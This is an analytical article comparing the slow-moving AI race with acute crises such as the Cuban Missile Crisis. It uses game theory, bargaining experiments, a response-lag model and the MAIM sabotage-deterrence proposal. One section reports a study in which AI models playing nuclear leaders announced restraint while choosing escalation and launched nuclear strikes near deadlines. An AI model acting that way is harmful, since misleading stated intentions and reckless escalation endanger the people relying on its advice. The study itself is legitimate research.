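# Why slow-moving AI races differ from acute crisis standoffs

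## Crises, races and the game of chicken

For thirteen days in October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. It was probably the closest the Cold War came to nuclear war, and scholars have used the Cuban Missile Crisis as the standard example of how nuclear powers threaten each other and how one comes to back down. Writers on artificial intelligence now draw on it too. Since about 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, companies and states, chiefly in the United States and China, have competed to build the most capable AI first. This race has already lasted more than a hundred times as long as the Cuban crisis. It did not begin with an ultimatum, and no government has set a deadline for anyone to give way.

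Whether the lessons of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis apply to a slow-moving AI race depends on what those lessons are. Strategists usually explain them using the game of chicken.

### The game of chicken

Two drivers, A and B, speed towards each other on a narrow road. Each can swerve or go straight. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight loses face, and if both go straight, they crash. The table lists the payoffs for each outcome, with A's first and B's second.

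| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The exact numbers are arbitrary. The game is chicken as long as each player prefers winning to a draw, a draw to losing, and losing to the crash.

An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither driver would gain by changing only their own choice. Suppose A drives straight. B then gets −1 from swerving and −10 from driving straight, so B swerves. When B swerves, A does best to drive straight, so this pair of choices is an equilibrium. In the other equilibrium, B drives straight and A swerves. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by driving straight.

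In another equilibrium, both drivers choose partly at random. If B drives straight with probability *p*, then A's expected payoff is −*p* from swerving and (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*, from driving straight. The two are equal when *p* is 1/10, so each driver goes straight one time in ten, and they crash one time in a hundred. If the payoff from a crash is −100 instead of −10, each driver goes straight one time in a hundred, and they crash one time in ten thousand. A worse crash makes both drivers less likely to go straight, but the probability of a crash never reaches zero.

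Strategists have focused more on the two equilibria with a clear winner, since each side wants a different one. A driver can secure their preferred one by becoming visibly unable to swerve, for example by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. This works only if the other driver sees it, still has time to react, and has not done the same. In the AI race, swerving would mean slowing or stopping a line of development.

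### Brinkmanship

Governments cannot commit themselves as easily as a driver who throws away the steering wheel. A leader who threatens nuclear war unless a rival removes some missiles is also threatening their own population, so the rival may reasonably doubt that the threat would be carried out. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) offered a way round this problem in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A leader who would never choose war can still take steps that make it more likely, such as putting troops on alert or sending ships close to the rival's, and events may then slip out of anyone's control. The threat is credible because war could start without anyone deciding to start it.

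History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells the mountaineering analogy from Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence*. Two climbers roped together quarrel beside a crevasse. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, because the jumper would die too. But either can edge towards the drop, where the footing is bad, and each step raises the chance that both will fall. This is brinkmanship, which means pressing a rival by deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017) notes that *The Strategy of Conflict* may have helped to popularise the word but did not introduce it.

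Such a threat need not make war certain, and the payoffs in the table show how much risk it needs. Suppose B can either give way, for a payoff of −1, or hold out. If B holds out, it wins and gets 1, unless war breaks out first, which happens with probability *r* and gives B −10. B's expected payoff from holding out is then 1 − 11*r*, so B will prefer to give way once *r* passes 2/11, or about 18%.

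A runs the same risk, though, and has a limit too. If A would lose 3 instead of 1 by backing down, its limit is 4/11, or about 36%, and B should give way first. The side with more to lose by retreating can therefore press harder, provided the other side knows it. Brinkmanship fails when one side misjudges the other's limit, but it can also fail when both judge correctly, if the accident happens before either side backs down.

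### What makes a crisis acute

Political scientists use the word "crisis" more narrowly than most people do. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, a dataset of crises between states, define a foreign policy crisis as a change in a state's situation that leads its highest-level decision-makers to perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond, and a high probability that the state will become involved in military hostilities. A confrontation that meets all three conditions is an acute crisis. If leaders perceive the threat and the time limit but no increased chance of fighting, the project's researchers call it a near crisis.

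Because the definition rests on perception, a dangerous situation can exist for some time before it becomes a crisis, as happened in Cuba in 1962. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided that spring to put nuclear missiles on the island, and Soviet ships secretly carried troops and equipment there over the summer. The first missiles arrived in September. President John F. Kennedy warned publicly that month against offensive missiles in Cuba, while Soviet officials denied any such plan. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites in the west of the island. Analysts recognised them the next day, and Kennedy's aides told him on the morning of 16 October.

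For Washington, the crisis began when American leaders saw photographs of the missiles in Cuba. The missiles had been there for weeks, but the photographs made the threat visible. The construction work also gave the leaders a deadline, because an air strike would become far more dangerous once the missiles were ready to fire.

Kennedy and a small circle of advisers spent the next six days debating in secret, mainly over whether to bomb the sites or blockade the island. On 22 October Kennedy revealed the missiles in a televised speech, demanded their removal and announced a naval blockade, which he called by the milder name "quarantine". It took effect on 24 October, and Soviet ships with military cargo stopped or turned back. The blockade left the next move to Khrushchev, though it could not remove the missiles already in Cuba. It also brought the two navies close enough that a clash might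 start without an order from either capital.

The crisis nearly escalated several times on 27 October. Local Soviet commanders in Cuba ordered the shooting down of a U-2 without Moscow's permission, and its pilot was killed. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The next day, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles from Cuba. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, a concession both governments kept secret.

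In the game's terms, Khrushchev swerved, at least as far as the public could see. The case also fits the model unusually well because each leader could give orders that his side would mostly follow, both knew what they were arguing about, and both could tell when the other had given way.

### The AI race in December 2026

The AI race has more players than a game of chicken. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. Meta and SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, also compete in the United States, and the main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The American and Chinese governments fund, regulate and sometimes obstruct this work, but companies do most of it.

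American officials describe AI development as a contest between nations. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* opens with clips in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the United States an "AI superpower" with China well behind, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the country cannot lose "the AI arms race". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

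It is less clear that China is in the same race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the race narrative has taken hold in the United States, but that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability). Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon system, although the competition could include an arms race in military uses of AI. "Race" seems a fair description of what the companies are doing, but it should not suggest that everyone has the same goal.

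A common gauge of how fast AI is progressing is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains in detail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. Researchers fit a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human completion time, and find the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the AI works, and an AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person.

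*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon measure, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at seven months.

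Even at the recent pace, the horizon grows by only about 9% in thirteen days. A government that spent two weeks arguing about a rival's advance would face much the same situation at the end, which Kennedy's advisers could not count on. The AI race is slow compared with a crisis like theirs because it unfolds over years rather than days, but it is extremely fast by the standards of most other technologies.

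The measure's most important limit is that its tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Models do worse on less clearly defined work. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Choosing a research direction is also open-ended, so rapid progress on software tasks does not by itself show that AI can soon run AI research alone.

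More direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic let outsiders see internal information. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers", but the headline estimate was released. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI.

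Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI development, moved their predictions forward as a result. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. The estimate behind the forecast has a wide range and covers only one company, so the date deserves less confidence than the trend toward faster progress. That trend matters because a race that keeps speeding up leaves governments less and less time to think.

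### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Much of the argument over crisis lessons and AI concerns Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

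The reasoning starts with a state that seeks dominance through AI. If that state loses control of its AI, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may become strong enough to dictate to the rest. Rivals have reason to stop the project either way, and MAIM is the situation in which each state expects its rivals to do so. Their options escalate from spying to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or quietly degrading a training run. After that come open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical strikes, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

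Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is already the default between AI superpowers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Burying a data centre, for instance, could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. They expect a standoff that postpones superintelligence. To keep it from turning into a wider war, they recommend that states make clear to each other how their responses would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and open their projects to some inspection.

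Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack and cannot undo it, which is why its credibility troubled Schelling's generation. MAIM, though modelled on nuclear deterrence, threatens sabotage before the harm occurs. Because sabotage would remove at least part of the danger, a state has a clearer motive to carry it out, which makes threats on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder fairly believable. Threats higher up, where one nuclear power would be bombing another's data centres, are again hard to believe. Critics also dispute whether states could agree on a red line for sabotage, and whether they could see a rival approaching it.

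### Where the comparison may fail

Hatz argues that nuclear analogies can be useful despite the common objection that AI is too different, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. An AI race differs from an acute crisis in several ways. It gives rivals more time to notice and answer each other's moves than a crisis, which has a deadline. Unlike drivers in a game of chicken, who know where they would crash, AI developers have no agreed point at which to back down. A new data centre is less clearly hostile than a blockade, since it may be an ordinary investment. Companies make many of the main decisions in the AI race, whereas two national leaders made them in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A rival's software is also harder to observe than a missile site, which can be photographed. Power may shift between states gradually or suddenly, and the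 speed of the shift affects how tempted they are to strike first. The race may also speed up, and could produce an acute crisis.

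## Deadlines, pace and the chance to respond

Unlike an acute crisis, the AI race has no deadline that forces leaders to decide, so they can keep putting the decision off. But a long race also gives rivals time to respond to each other's moves, and a rival who expects a response has less to gain by cheating. Laboratory evidence that expecting a response discourages cheating is fairly strong, although the effect depends on how quickly the response comes.

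### What a deadline does

A deadline's most obvious effect is on leaders' attention. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study of how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises, reports that the recorded meetings of Kennedy and his advisers during the Cuban crisis run to 43 hours. Few policy questions get that much of a president's time in under two weeks.

A deadline also means that doing nothing has consequences. Kennedy could not wait and see, because the missiles in Cuba would soon be ready to fire. The pressure a deadline creates depends on what will happen if no one acts. People tend to let a deadline pass if little will happen when they miss it.

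Bargainers who face a deadline often save their concessions for the end. Each side hopes the other will give way first, and loses little by waiting until time has almost run out. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker documented this "deadline effect" in bargaining experiments in 1988. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) reviewed the evidence in *Bargaining under a deadline* and judged the bunching of agreements near the end to be far more robust than other features of the experiments' results. It also happens outside the laboratory. In one sample of civil lawsuits they cite, 70% settled in the last 30 days before the trial, and 13% settled on the day of the trial.

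Gneezy and colleagues ran the same bargaining game with and without a deadline. A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens. If the responder rejects the offer, the proposer must either raise it or end the game, which leaves both with nothing. Without a deadline, a responder who cares only about money should in theory keep rejecting offers until they reach 24 tokens, because the proposer would rather give up one more token than get none. A deadline reverses the prediction, because the proposer can wait until the last second and offer a single token, which the responder must accept or get nothing.

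Real players avoided both extremes, but the deadline moved them in the expected direction. Responders accepted 13.3 tokens on average with no deadline, 11.5 with a three-minute deadline and 10.5 with a one-minute deadline. In this game, a deadline helped the player who could make the last offer. It also seems to have prevented some agreements. Pairs agreed in about 87% of games with no deadline, 80% with three minutes and 78% with one.

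A separate experiment, *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, points to a similar downside. Tighter deadlines hardly changed people's first proposals or their concessions, but more pairs failed to agree, especially those whose first proposals conflicted. Fewer pairs settled on an equal split.

Each game in the study by Gneezy and colleagues was worth $1.25, so we can infer little about nuclear powers from the size of these effects. But the general pattern resembles the end of the Cuban crisis. On the evening of 27 October, the president's brother Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that Washington needed an answer the next day. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October. The same pressure could have led to an American attack if he had answered differently or too late.

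### Drift without a deadline

Without a deadline, a serious problem can go unsolved for years even when everyone knows about it. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) call this a creeping crisis. They mean a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, with smaller events warning of it. Attention to the threat comes and goes, and the authorities never fully deal with it. The Swedish Defence University's *Imagining the consequences of creeping crises* (2021) gives climate change, pandemics, drug-resistant bacteria, migration and cyber threats as examples.

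A creeping crisis has no clear beginning or end. People may miss it altogether, or agree that it is urgent and still do too little. Its apparent peak may turn out to be a warning of something worse.

Governments handle risks and crises differently, which is part of the difficulty. An article from the London School of Economics (LSE) distinguishes the two by urgency and uncertainty. A risk is not urgent, and people know what the danger is and roughly how likely it is. A crisis is both urgent and uncertain. Creeping crises fall between the two, and the AI race is a good example because it has much of the uncertainty of a crisis without the urgency. A regulator used to known risks lacks the numbers it would normally rely on, and a crisis team has no event that would prompt anyone to assemble it.

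A government in the AI race loses very little by waiting a fortnight, but if it keeps postponing action on those grounds for a year, it will face far more capable systems. The race has no deadline like the date on which the Cuban missiles would have been ready. If governments do nothing about AI, companies keep training models, and there is no particular day on which waiting becomes a mistake.

The idea of a creeping crisis is better for describing neglect than for predicting its consequences. It is easy to apply after a slow problem has become an emergency, but much harder to use in advance to identify which slow problems will become emergencies. It gives a reason to expect governments to respond late to the AI race, but it does not show that the race will end in an acute crisis.

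### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders who are losing may also respond to a deadline by gambling, and Payne's simulation contains some extreme cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced their intentions and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

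The models could choose actions ranging from complete surrender, which Payne scored at −95, to all-out nuclear war, which he scored at 1,000. They saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. The software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one to imitate accidents and unauthorised actions. Only the side whose choice was replaced knew that the escalation was unintended.

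Nine of the games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its most escalatory action in each open-ended game had a median score of 175, which corresponds to nuclear posturing. With a deadline, the median was 900, which is above the threshold for threatening a strategic nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude's median peak was around 850 in both groups.

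In one game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns mostly acting with restraint, and sometimes did less than it had announced. From this pattern, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the next turn. With the deadline close, GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then turned this into all-out nuclear war. Both of the all-out wars that GPT-5.2 started resulted from such accidents. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once, also in a game with a deadline.

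In the bargaining experiments, people facing a deadline tended to concede at the end, but no model in Payne's games ever made a concession, even a symbolic one. Some escalated at the end instead. A deadline seems to force a choice without determining whether a side concedes or escalates. That may depend on whether the losing side can see an acceptable way to lose, as Khrushchev could once Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba.

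The main reason to be careful with this result is that the games with and without deadlines used different scenarios. The open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts in power, whereas the games with deadlines included a fight for a regime's survival and the fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 may have escalated because more was at stake. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate this explanation from the effect of the time limit, but thinks the time limit is probably responsible, because each model behaved fairly consistently across scenarios. Playing each scenario both with and without a deadline would be a better test.

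The number of games is also small, and the scores only rank the actions, so 900 does not mean about five times as much escalation as 175. Most importantly, AI models are not national leaders. Fear of nuclear war strongly influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Payne suggests that the models may have used nuclear weapons so readily partly because they lack this fear. The simulation shows that some AI models act very differently under a time limit, which matters if governments want their advice in a crisis, but it is much weaker evidence about how people behave.

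### Time to answer each move

The main advantage of a slow race is that rivals can respond to each other. Suppose two AI developers have agreed to hold back. Either might gain by secretly pushing ahead, but the gain depends on how soon the other finds out and stops holding back too.

Economists usually study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a reward, *R*. If both defect, each gets a lower payoff, *P*. If only one defects, the defector gets the highest payoff, *T*, and the cooperator gets the lowest. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

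In chicken, by contrast, a driver who expects the other to go straight does better to swerve. Which game fits the AI race depends on what the developers believe. If they think losing the race is worse than racing, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they think an all-out race would end in disaster for everyone, they are closer to chicken. An agreement to hold back is harder to sustain in a prisoner's dilemma, so that is the case considered here.

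In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested how much the speed of response affects cooperation. They had students at the University of California, Santa Cruz play the prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time, with a different partner each time. In one version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, and saw their partner's choice almost instantly. In another, the software divided the minute into eight parts, and players learned what their partner had done only at the end of each part. In the third, they made one choice for the whole minute. The possible earnings were the same in all three versions.

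Once the players had some practice, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 89% when they could respond at any time. It was 25% when the game was split into eight parts and zero when they made a single choice.

Players who could respond at any time usually matched a defection within about 0.6 seconds, so the defector got the higher payoff only briefly, usually earning less than one extra cent. The defector also risked losing the reward for cooperation during the rest of the minute. Quick responses made it less risky to offer cooperation too, since a player whose offer got no answer could withdraw it at once. When someone defected before the last ten seconds, the pair went back to cooperating 85% of the time.

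In a second set of sessions, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of parts from 2 to 60. Cooperation fell almost in a straight line as the forced delay grew. Their model predicts a median cooperation rate of

1 − √2 × *Tτ* / (*R* − *P*),

where *τ* is the delay as a share of the whole period. With the payoffs they used here (*T* = 18, *R* = 10 and *P* = 4), cooperation should reach zero when the delay is a little under a quarter of the period. This is close to what happened. When the minute had only two or four parts, cooperation never got going.

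The formula depends on the delay as a share of the whole period, so a slow contest helps cooperation only if responses are quick by comparison. In the early 1990s, for example, American airlines began using a computer system that let them change their fares rapidly and watch their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, this helped them keep prices high, at a cost to consumers of up to $2 billion. An airline had little reason to undercut the others if they could match its new fare almost immediately. The American response in Cuba was much slower relative to the time available, since some of the missiles were nearly ready when the blockade began.

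Cooperation in the laboratory collapsed at the very end. The cooperation rate stayed above 75% until five seconds before the end and above half until the final second. By the end, most players had defected. Unlike AI developers, the players could see exactly how much time was left. An uncertain ending might help, because nobody can plan to defect just before it.

Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, tested this in Bologna. Their games with a known end at 60 seconds closely reproduced the earlier result, with median cooperation of 91% among experienced players. Making the ending random, with an average length of 60 seconds, made almost no difference. In shorter games, averaging 20 seconds, players cooperated 52% of the time when the ending was random, compared with 63% when they knew the end.

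Bigoni and colleagues attribute the gap to how people learn. When some games last much longer than others, players find it harder to work out which strategy works best, so they take longer to stop defecting. Each player in Bologna had 23 games to learn this. AI developers are unlikely to have a second race, so the high cooperation rates among experienced players probably overstate how much developers would cooperate.

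The AI race also differs from these experiments because it has more than two players, and each can hold back to any degree. A company can delay a model by a month or cut a training run by a tenth, and each rival can do slightly more or less. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025) studied groups of two to nine people, again in continuous time with a random ending. They set the payoffs so that the gain from being the only defector was the same in every group. When players could only cooperate or defect, pairs cooperated 57% of the time on average, compared with 13% for groups of nine.

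In other sessions, players could move a slider to any point between full defection and full cooperation. This sharply reduced cooperation, even though players could start with a small amount and raise it as they came to trust each other. Too few players were willing to raise their own level first and hope that the others would follow. Almost no groups reached full cooperation, and those that did were pairs.

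Martinez-Martinez and Normann note that earlier experiments found smaller effects. One compared a choice of two actions with a choice of ten and found no difference for pairs, although it used fixed rounds and a known ending. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but Martinez-Martinez and Normann's result still gives some reason to doubt that AI rivals would build up restraint in small steps. The players in their experiment could also see how much the rest of their group was cooperating at every moment, whereas AI developers know much less about what their rivals are doing.

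### How slow a response can be

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how long a response to cheating can take before an agreement to hold back fails. Suppose two developers are holding back, and each gets a payoff of *R* per month. One of them secretly pushes ahead and gets *T* per month until the other notices and responds. After that, both race, and each gets *P* per month. The response lag, *L*, is the time between the secret move and an effective response, including the time needed to notice.

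Neither developer knows when the race will end. If it ends at a constant monthly rate *r*, its expected length is 1/*r* months, so *r* is 1/24 for a race expected to last two years. The chance that the race is still going when the response arrives after *L* months is e^(−*rL*).

A developer that keeps holding back can expect a total of *R*/*r*. One that cheats can expect

[*T*(1 − e^(−*rL*)) + *P*e^(−*rL*)] / *r*.

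The first part is what the cheater gets before the response, and the second is what it gets afterwards. Restraint holds if cheating is worth no more than holding back, which is true when

(*R* − *P*)e^(−*rL*) ≥ (*T* − *R*)(1 − e^(−*rL*)).

The left side represents what the cheater loses after the response, and the right side what it gains before. Solving for *L* gives the longest lag at which restraint still holds:

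*L* = (1/*r*) × ln[(*T* − *P*)/(*T* − *R*)].

If *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, cheating gains 2 a month until the response and loses 2 a month after it. Restraint therefore holds if the race has at least an even chance of still going when the response arrives. The response can take about 17 months in a race with an expected length of two years, but only about two months if the expected length is three months.

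The tolerable lag also depends on the payoffs. If *T* is 9 instead of 5, the lag in the two-year race falls from 17 months to 7. A harsher response lengthens it. If sabotage of the kind threatened under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction reduced the cheater's payoff from 1 to −3, the tolerable lag would double to 33 months, provided the cheater believed that the sabotage would happen and would work.

So far the calculation ignores the possibility that the cheater wins outright before anyone responds. To include it, suppose that a cheater who has not yet met a response gains an unbeatable lead at a constant rate *w*, and then goes on receiving *T* for as long as the race would have lasted. A response now comes in time only if the race has neither ended nor produced a winner, so *r* + *w* replaces *r* in the condition:

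(*R* − *P*)e^(−(*r*+*w*)*L*) ≥ (*T* − *R*)(1 − e^(−(*r*+*w*)*L*)).

The table gives the longest tolerable lag for *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1. The last two columns show what happens if an unopposed cheater would need an average of a year or three months to win.

| Expected length of the race | No decisive win possible | Win takes a year on average | Win takes three months on average |
|---|---|---|---|
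| Two years | 16.6 months | 5.5 months | 1.8 months |
| One year | 8.3 months | 4.2 months | 1.7 months |
| Three months | 2.1 months | 1.7 months | 1.0 month |

A longer race makes a great difference in the first column but very little in the last, where a cheater who can win in a few months will not be deterred by a response that comes after half a year. A bigger prize shortens the tolerable lag further. In a two-year race where a win would also take two years on average, the tolerable lag is 8.3 months if the winner receives 5 a month, and less than two months if the winner receives 25 a month.

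These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real payoffs. The model also assumes that the rival always detects cheating eventually, and that both sides then race for good. When the condition holds, restraint can last once both sides expect it, but mutual racing is also stable, because a developer that holds back alone falls behind.

One game in an experiment by Martinez-Martinez and Normann has the same threshold as the example above, so cooperation can last if the game has at least an even chance of continuing until the response. Players could respond within a fraction of a second in games that averaged a minute, which easily met this condition, but groups of nine still mostly defected. In a larger group, somebody is more likely to fail to cooperate, which makes cooperating riskier.

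In the AI race, the response lag includes the time a company or government needs to notice what a rival has done, decide what to do, and do it. Noticing may take a long time because AI progress is hard to see from outside. A developer that has kept its chips and staff can restart a paused training run fairly quickly, but one that gave them up under an agreement would first have to replace them. An agreement that makes it slow to start racing again may therefore be less stable than one that leaves each side ready to respond, even though the first looks like the stronger commitment.

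The rate of progress suggests that 17 months is too generous a limit. If the time horizon of AI models keeps growing at its recent pace, it will increase about 25-fold in 17 months, compared with about 50% in two. A cheater with a 17-month lead would probably have a much better chance of winning outright, and the tolerable lag shrinks as that chance grows. If progress speeds up, the time left in the race and the time a cheater needs to win could both shrink, while a government might still take as long as before to notice and decide.

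## No agreed point at which to swerve

Rivals can respond to each other's moves only if they know which moves call for a response. Both sides knew this in the Cuban missile crisis, because everyone understood what removing the missiles would mean. AI developers who wanted to hold back would first have to agree on what holding back means, because each new model is somewhat more capable than the last and none is an obvious place to stop.

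### Lines and gradients

Suppose two people have to split $100 without talking to each other, and get nothing unless their claims add up to exactly $100. Most people would claim $50, because they expect the other person to think of $50 too. The even split is a focal point, a solution that parties settle on without agreement because each expects the others to find it obvious. A focal point does not have to be fair or sensible, as long as it stands out.

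Schelling argued that focal points matter even when the parties can talk. A bargainer would usually accept a little less than they are asking for, and the other side knows it, so almost any position looks like one they might retreat from. Someone who drops their demand from 60% to 50% can plausibly stop there, but if they drop to 49%, the other side will expect them to keep sliding. Similarly, a retreating army can make a stand at a river because both armies expect it to. The advancing army can also halt there without losing its reputation for resolve or seeming to want everything beyond the river.

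Limits in war work best when what they allow differs in kind from what they forbid. Schelling's example was poison gas, which the European powers of the Second World War did not use against each other on the battlefield. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces a passage in which he points out that "no gas" is a simple rule, while "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and under what circumstances. An army that had used a little gas could use slightly more and claim it was following the same policy.

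In war, "no poison gas" is a clearer limit than "some gas", because any permitted amount differs only in degree from slightly more or slightly less. AI development also varies mostly by degree. A company that limits the size of its training runs will struggle to explain why the limit should not be 10% lower or higher, so its rivals have little reason to expect it to keep to that limit.

### Salami tactics

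A gradient also helps anyone who wants to use salami tactics, which means advancing in steps that are each too small to provoke a response. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the name to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi said he had cut off his rivals' supporters "like slices of salami".

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling suggests that a child must have invented salami tactics. A child who has been told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his bare feet in it. If nobody objects, he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. He wades about at the same depth, then goes a little deeper, arguing that it all averages out. Before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

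States can do the same because most commitments have vague limits. No government starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, so some level of intrusion always goes unanswered, and nobody knows exactly where that level ends. A challenger starts below it. If the challenger meets resistance, it calls the incident an accident and withdraws with little loss. If not, it repeats the intrusion until that becomes normal, then does slightly more. The defender ends up comparing each step with the previous one instead of with the original position.

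Suppose a response would do the defender 10 units of harm and each step does it 1. No single step is worth a response, although thirty of them do 30 units of harm. A far-sighted defender might respond to the first step anyway, but only if it believed that the other steps were coming and that responding now would prevent them. A clear line makes it easier to believe that more steps are coming. An army that crosses the river has shown that it will not stop at the obvious place, so the defender can weigh the harm of fighting against the loss of all the land beyond, not just the next few fields.

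Maass finds that salami tactics appeal more to states when retaliation would be damaging, when the other side is unlikely to reverse the gains, and when it is easy to present a rival with a fait accompli. AI development meets these conditions fairly well. Attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be very dangerous and would not make researchers forget what they had learned. The main difference is that nobody has to plan the small steps. Companies that are only trying to improve on their last model will produce the same series of steps as a government deliberately testing its rivals.

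Salami tactics can still fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had used them in Cuba for a long time before it took a step that Washington would not accept. He also suggested that states that cannot define their commitments exactly could defend against these tactics by getting a reputation for occasionally overreacting. A challenger who cannot tell which small step will bring a large response has reason to be careful with all of them.

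### North Korea's nuclear programme

North Korea's path to a nuclear weapon shows how a state can pass one limit after another without meeting the response its opponents had threatened. In March 1993, after inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. That November, President Bill Clinton said that North Korea could not be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb.

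In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon that contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. The way the operators removed the fuel destroyed evidence of how much plutonium the country had already made. The United States sought sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war, and the Pentagon drew up plans to bomb the site. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and negotiated a way to end the standoff. Under an agreement signed in October, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

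The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the treaty in January 2003. In May President George W. Bush said the United States would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea. Later that year North Korea announced that it had extracted the plutonium from the old fuel. It declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons and tested one on 9 October 2006. That day Bush warned it against passing nuclear weapons or material to anyone else, which set a new limit beyond the one North Korea had just crossed. The United Nations imposed sanctions, but nobody attacked.

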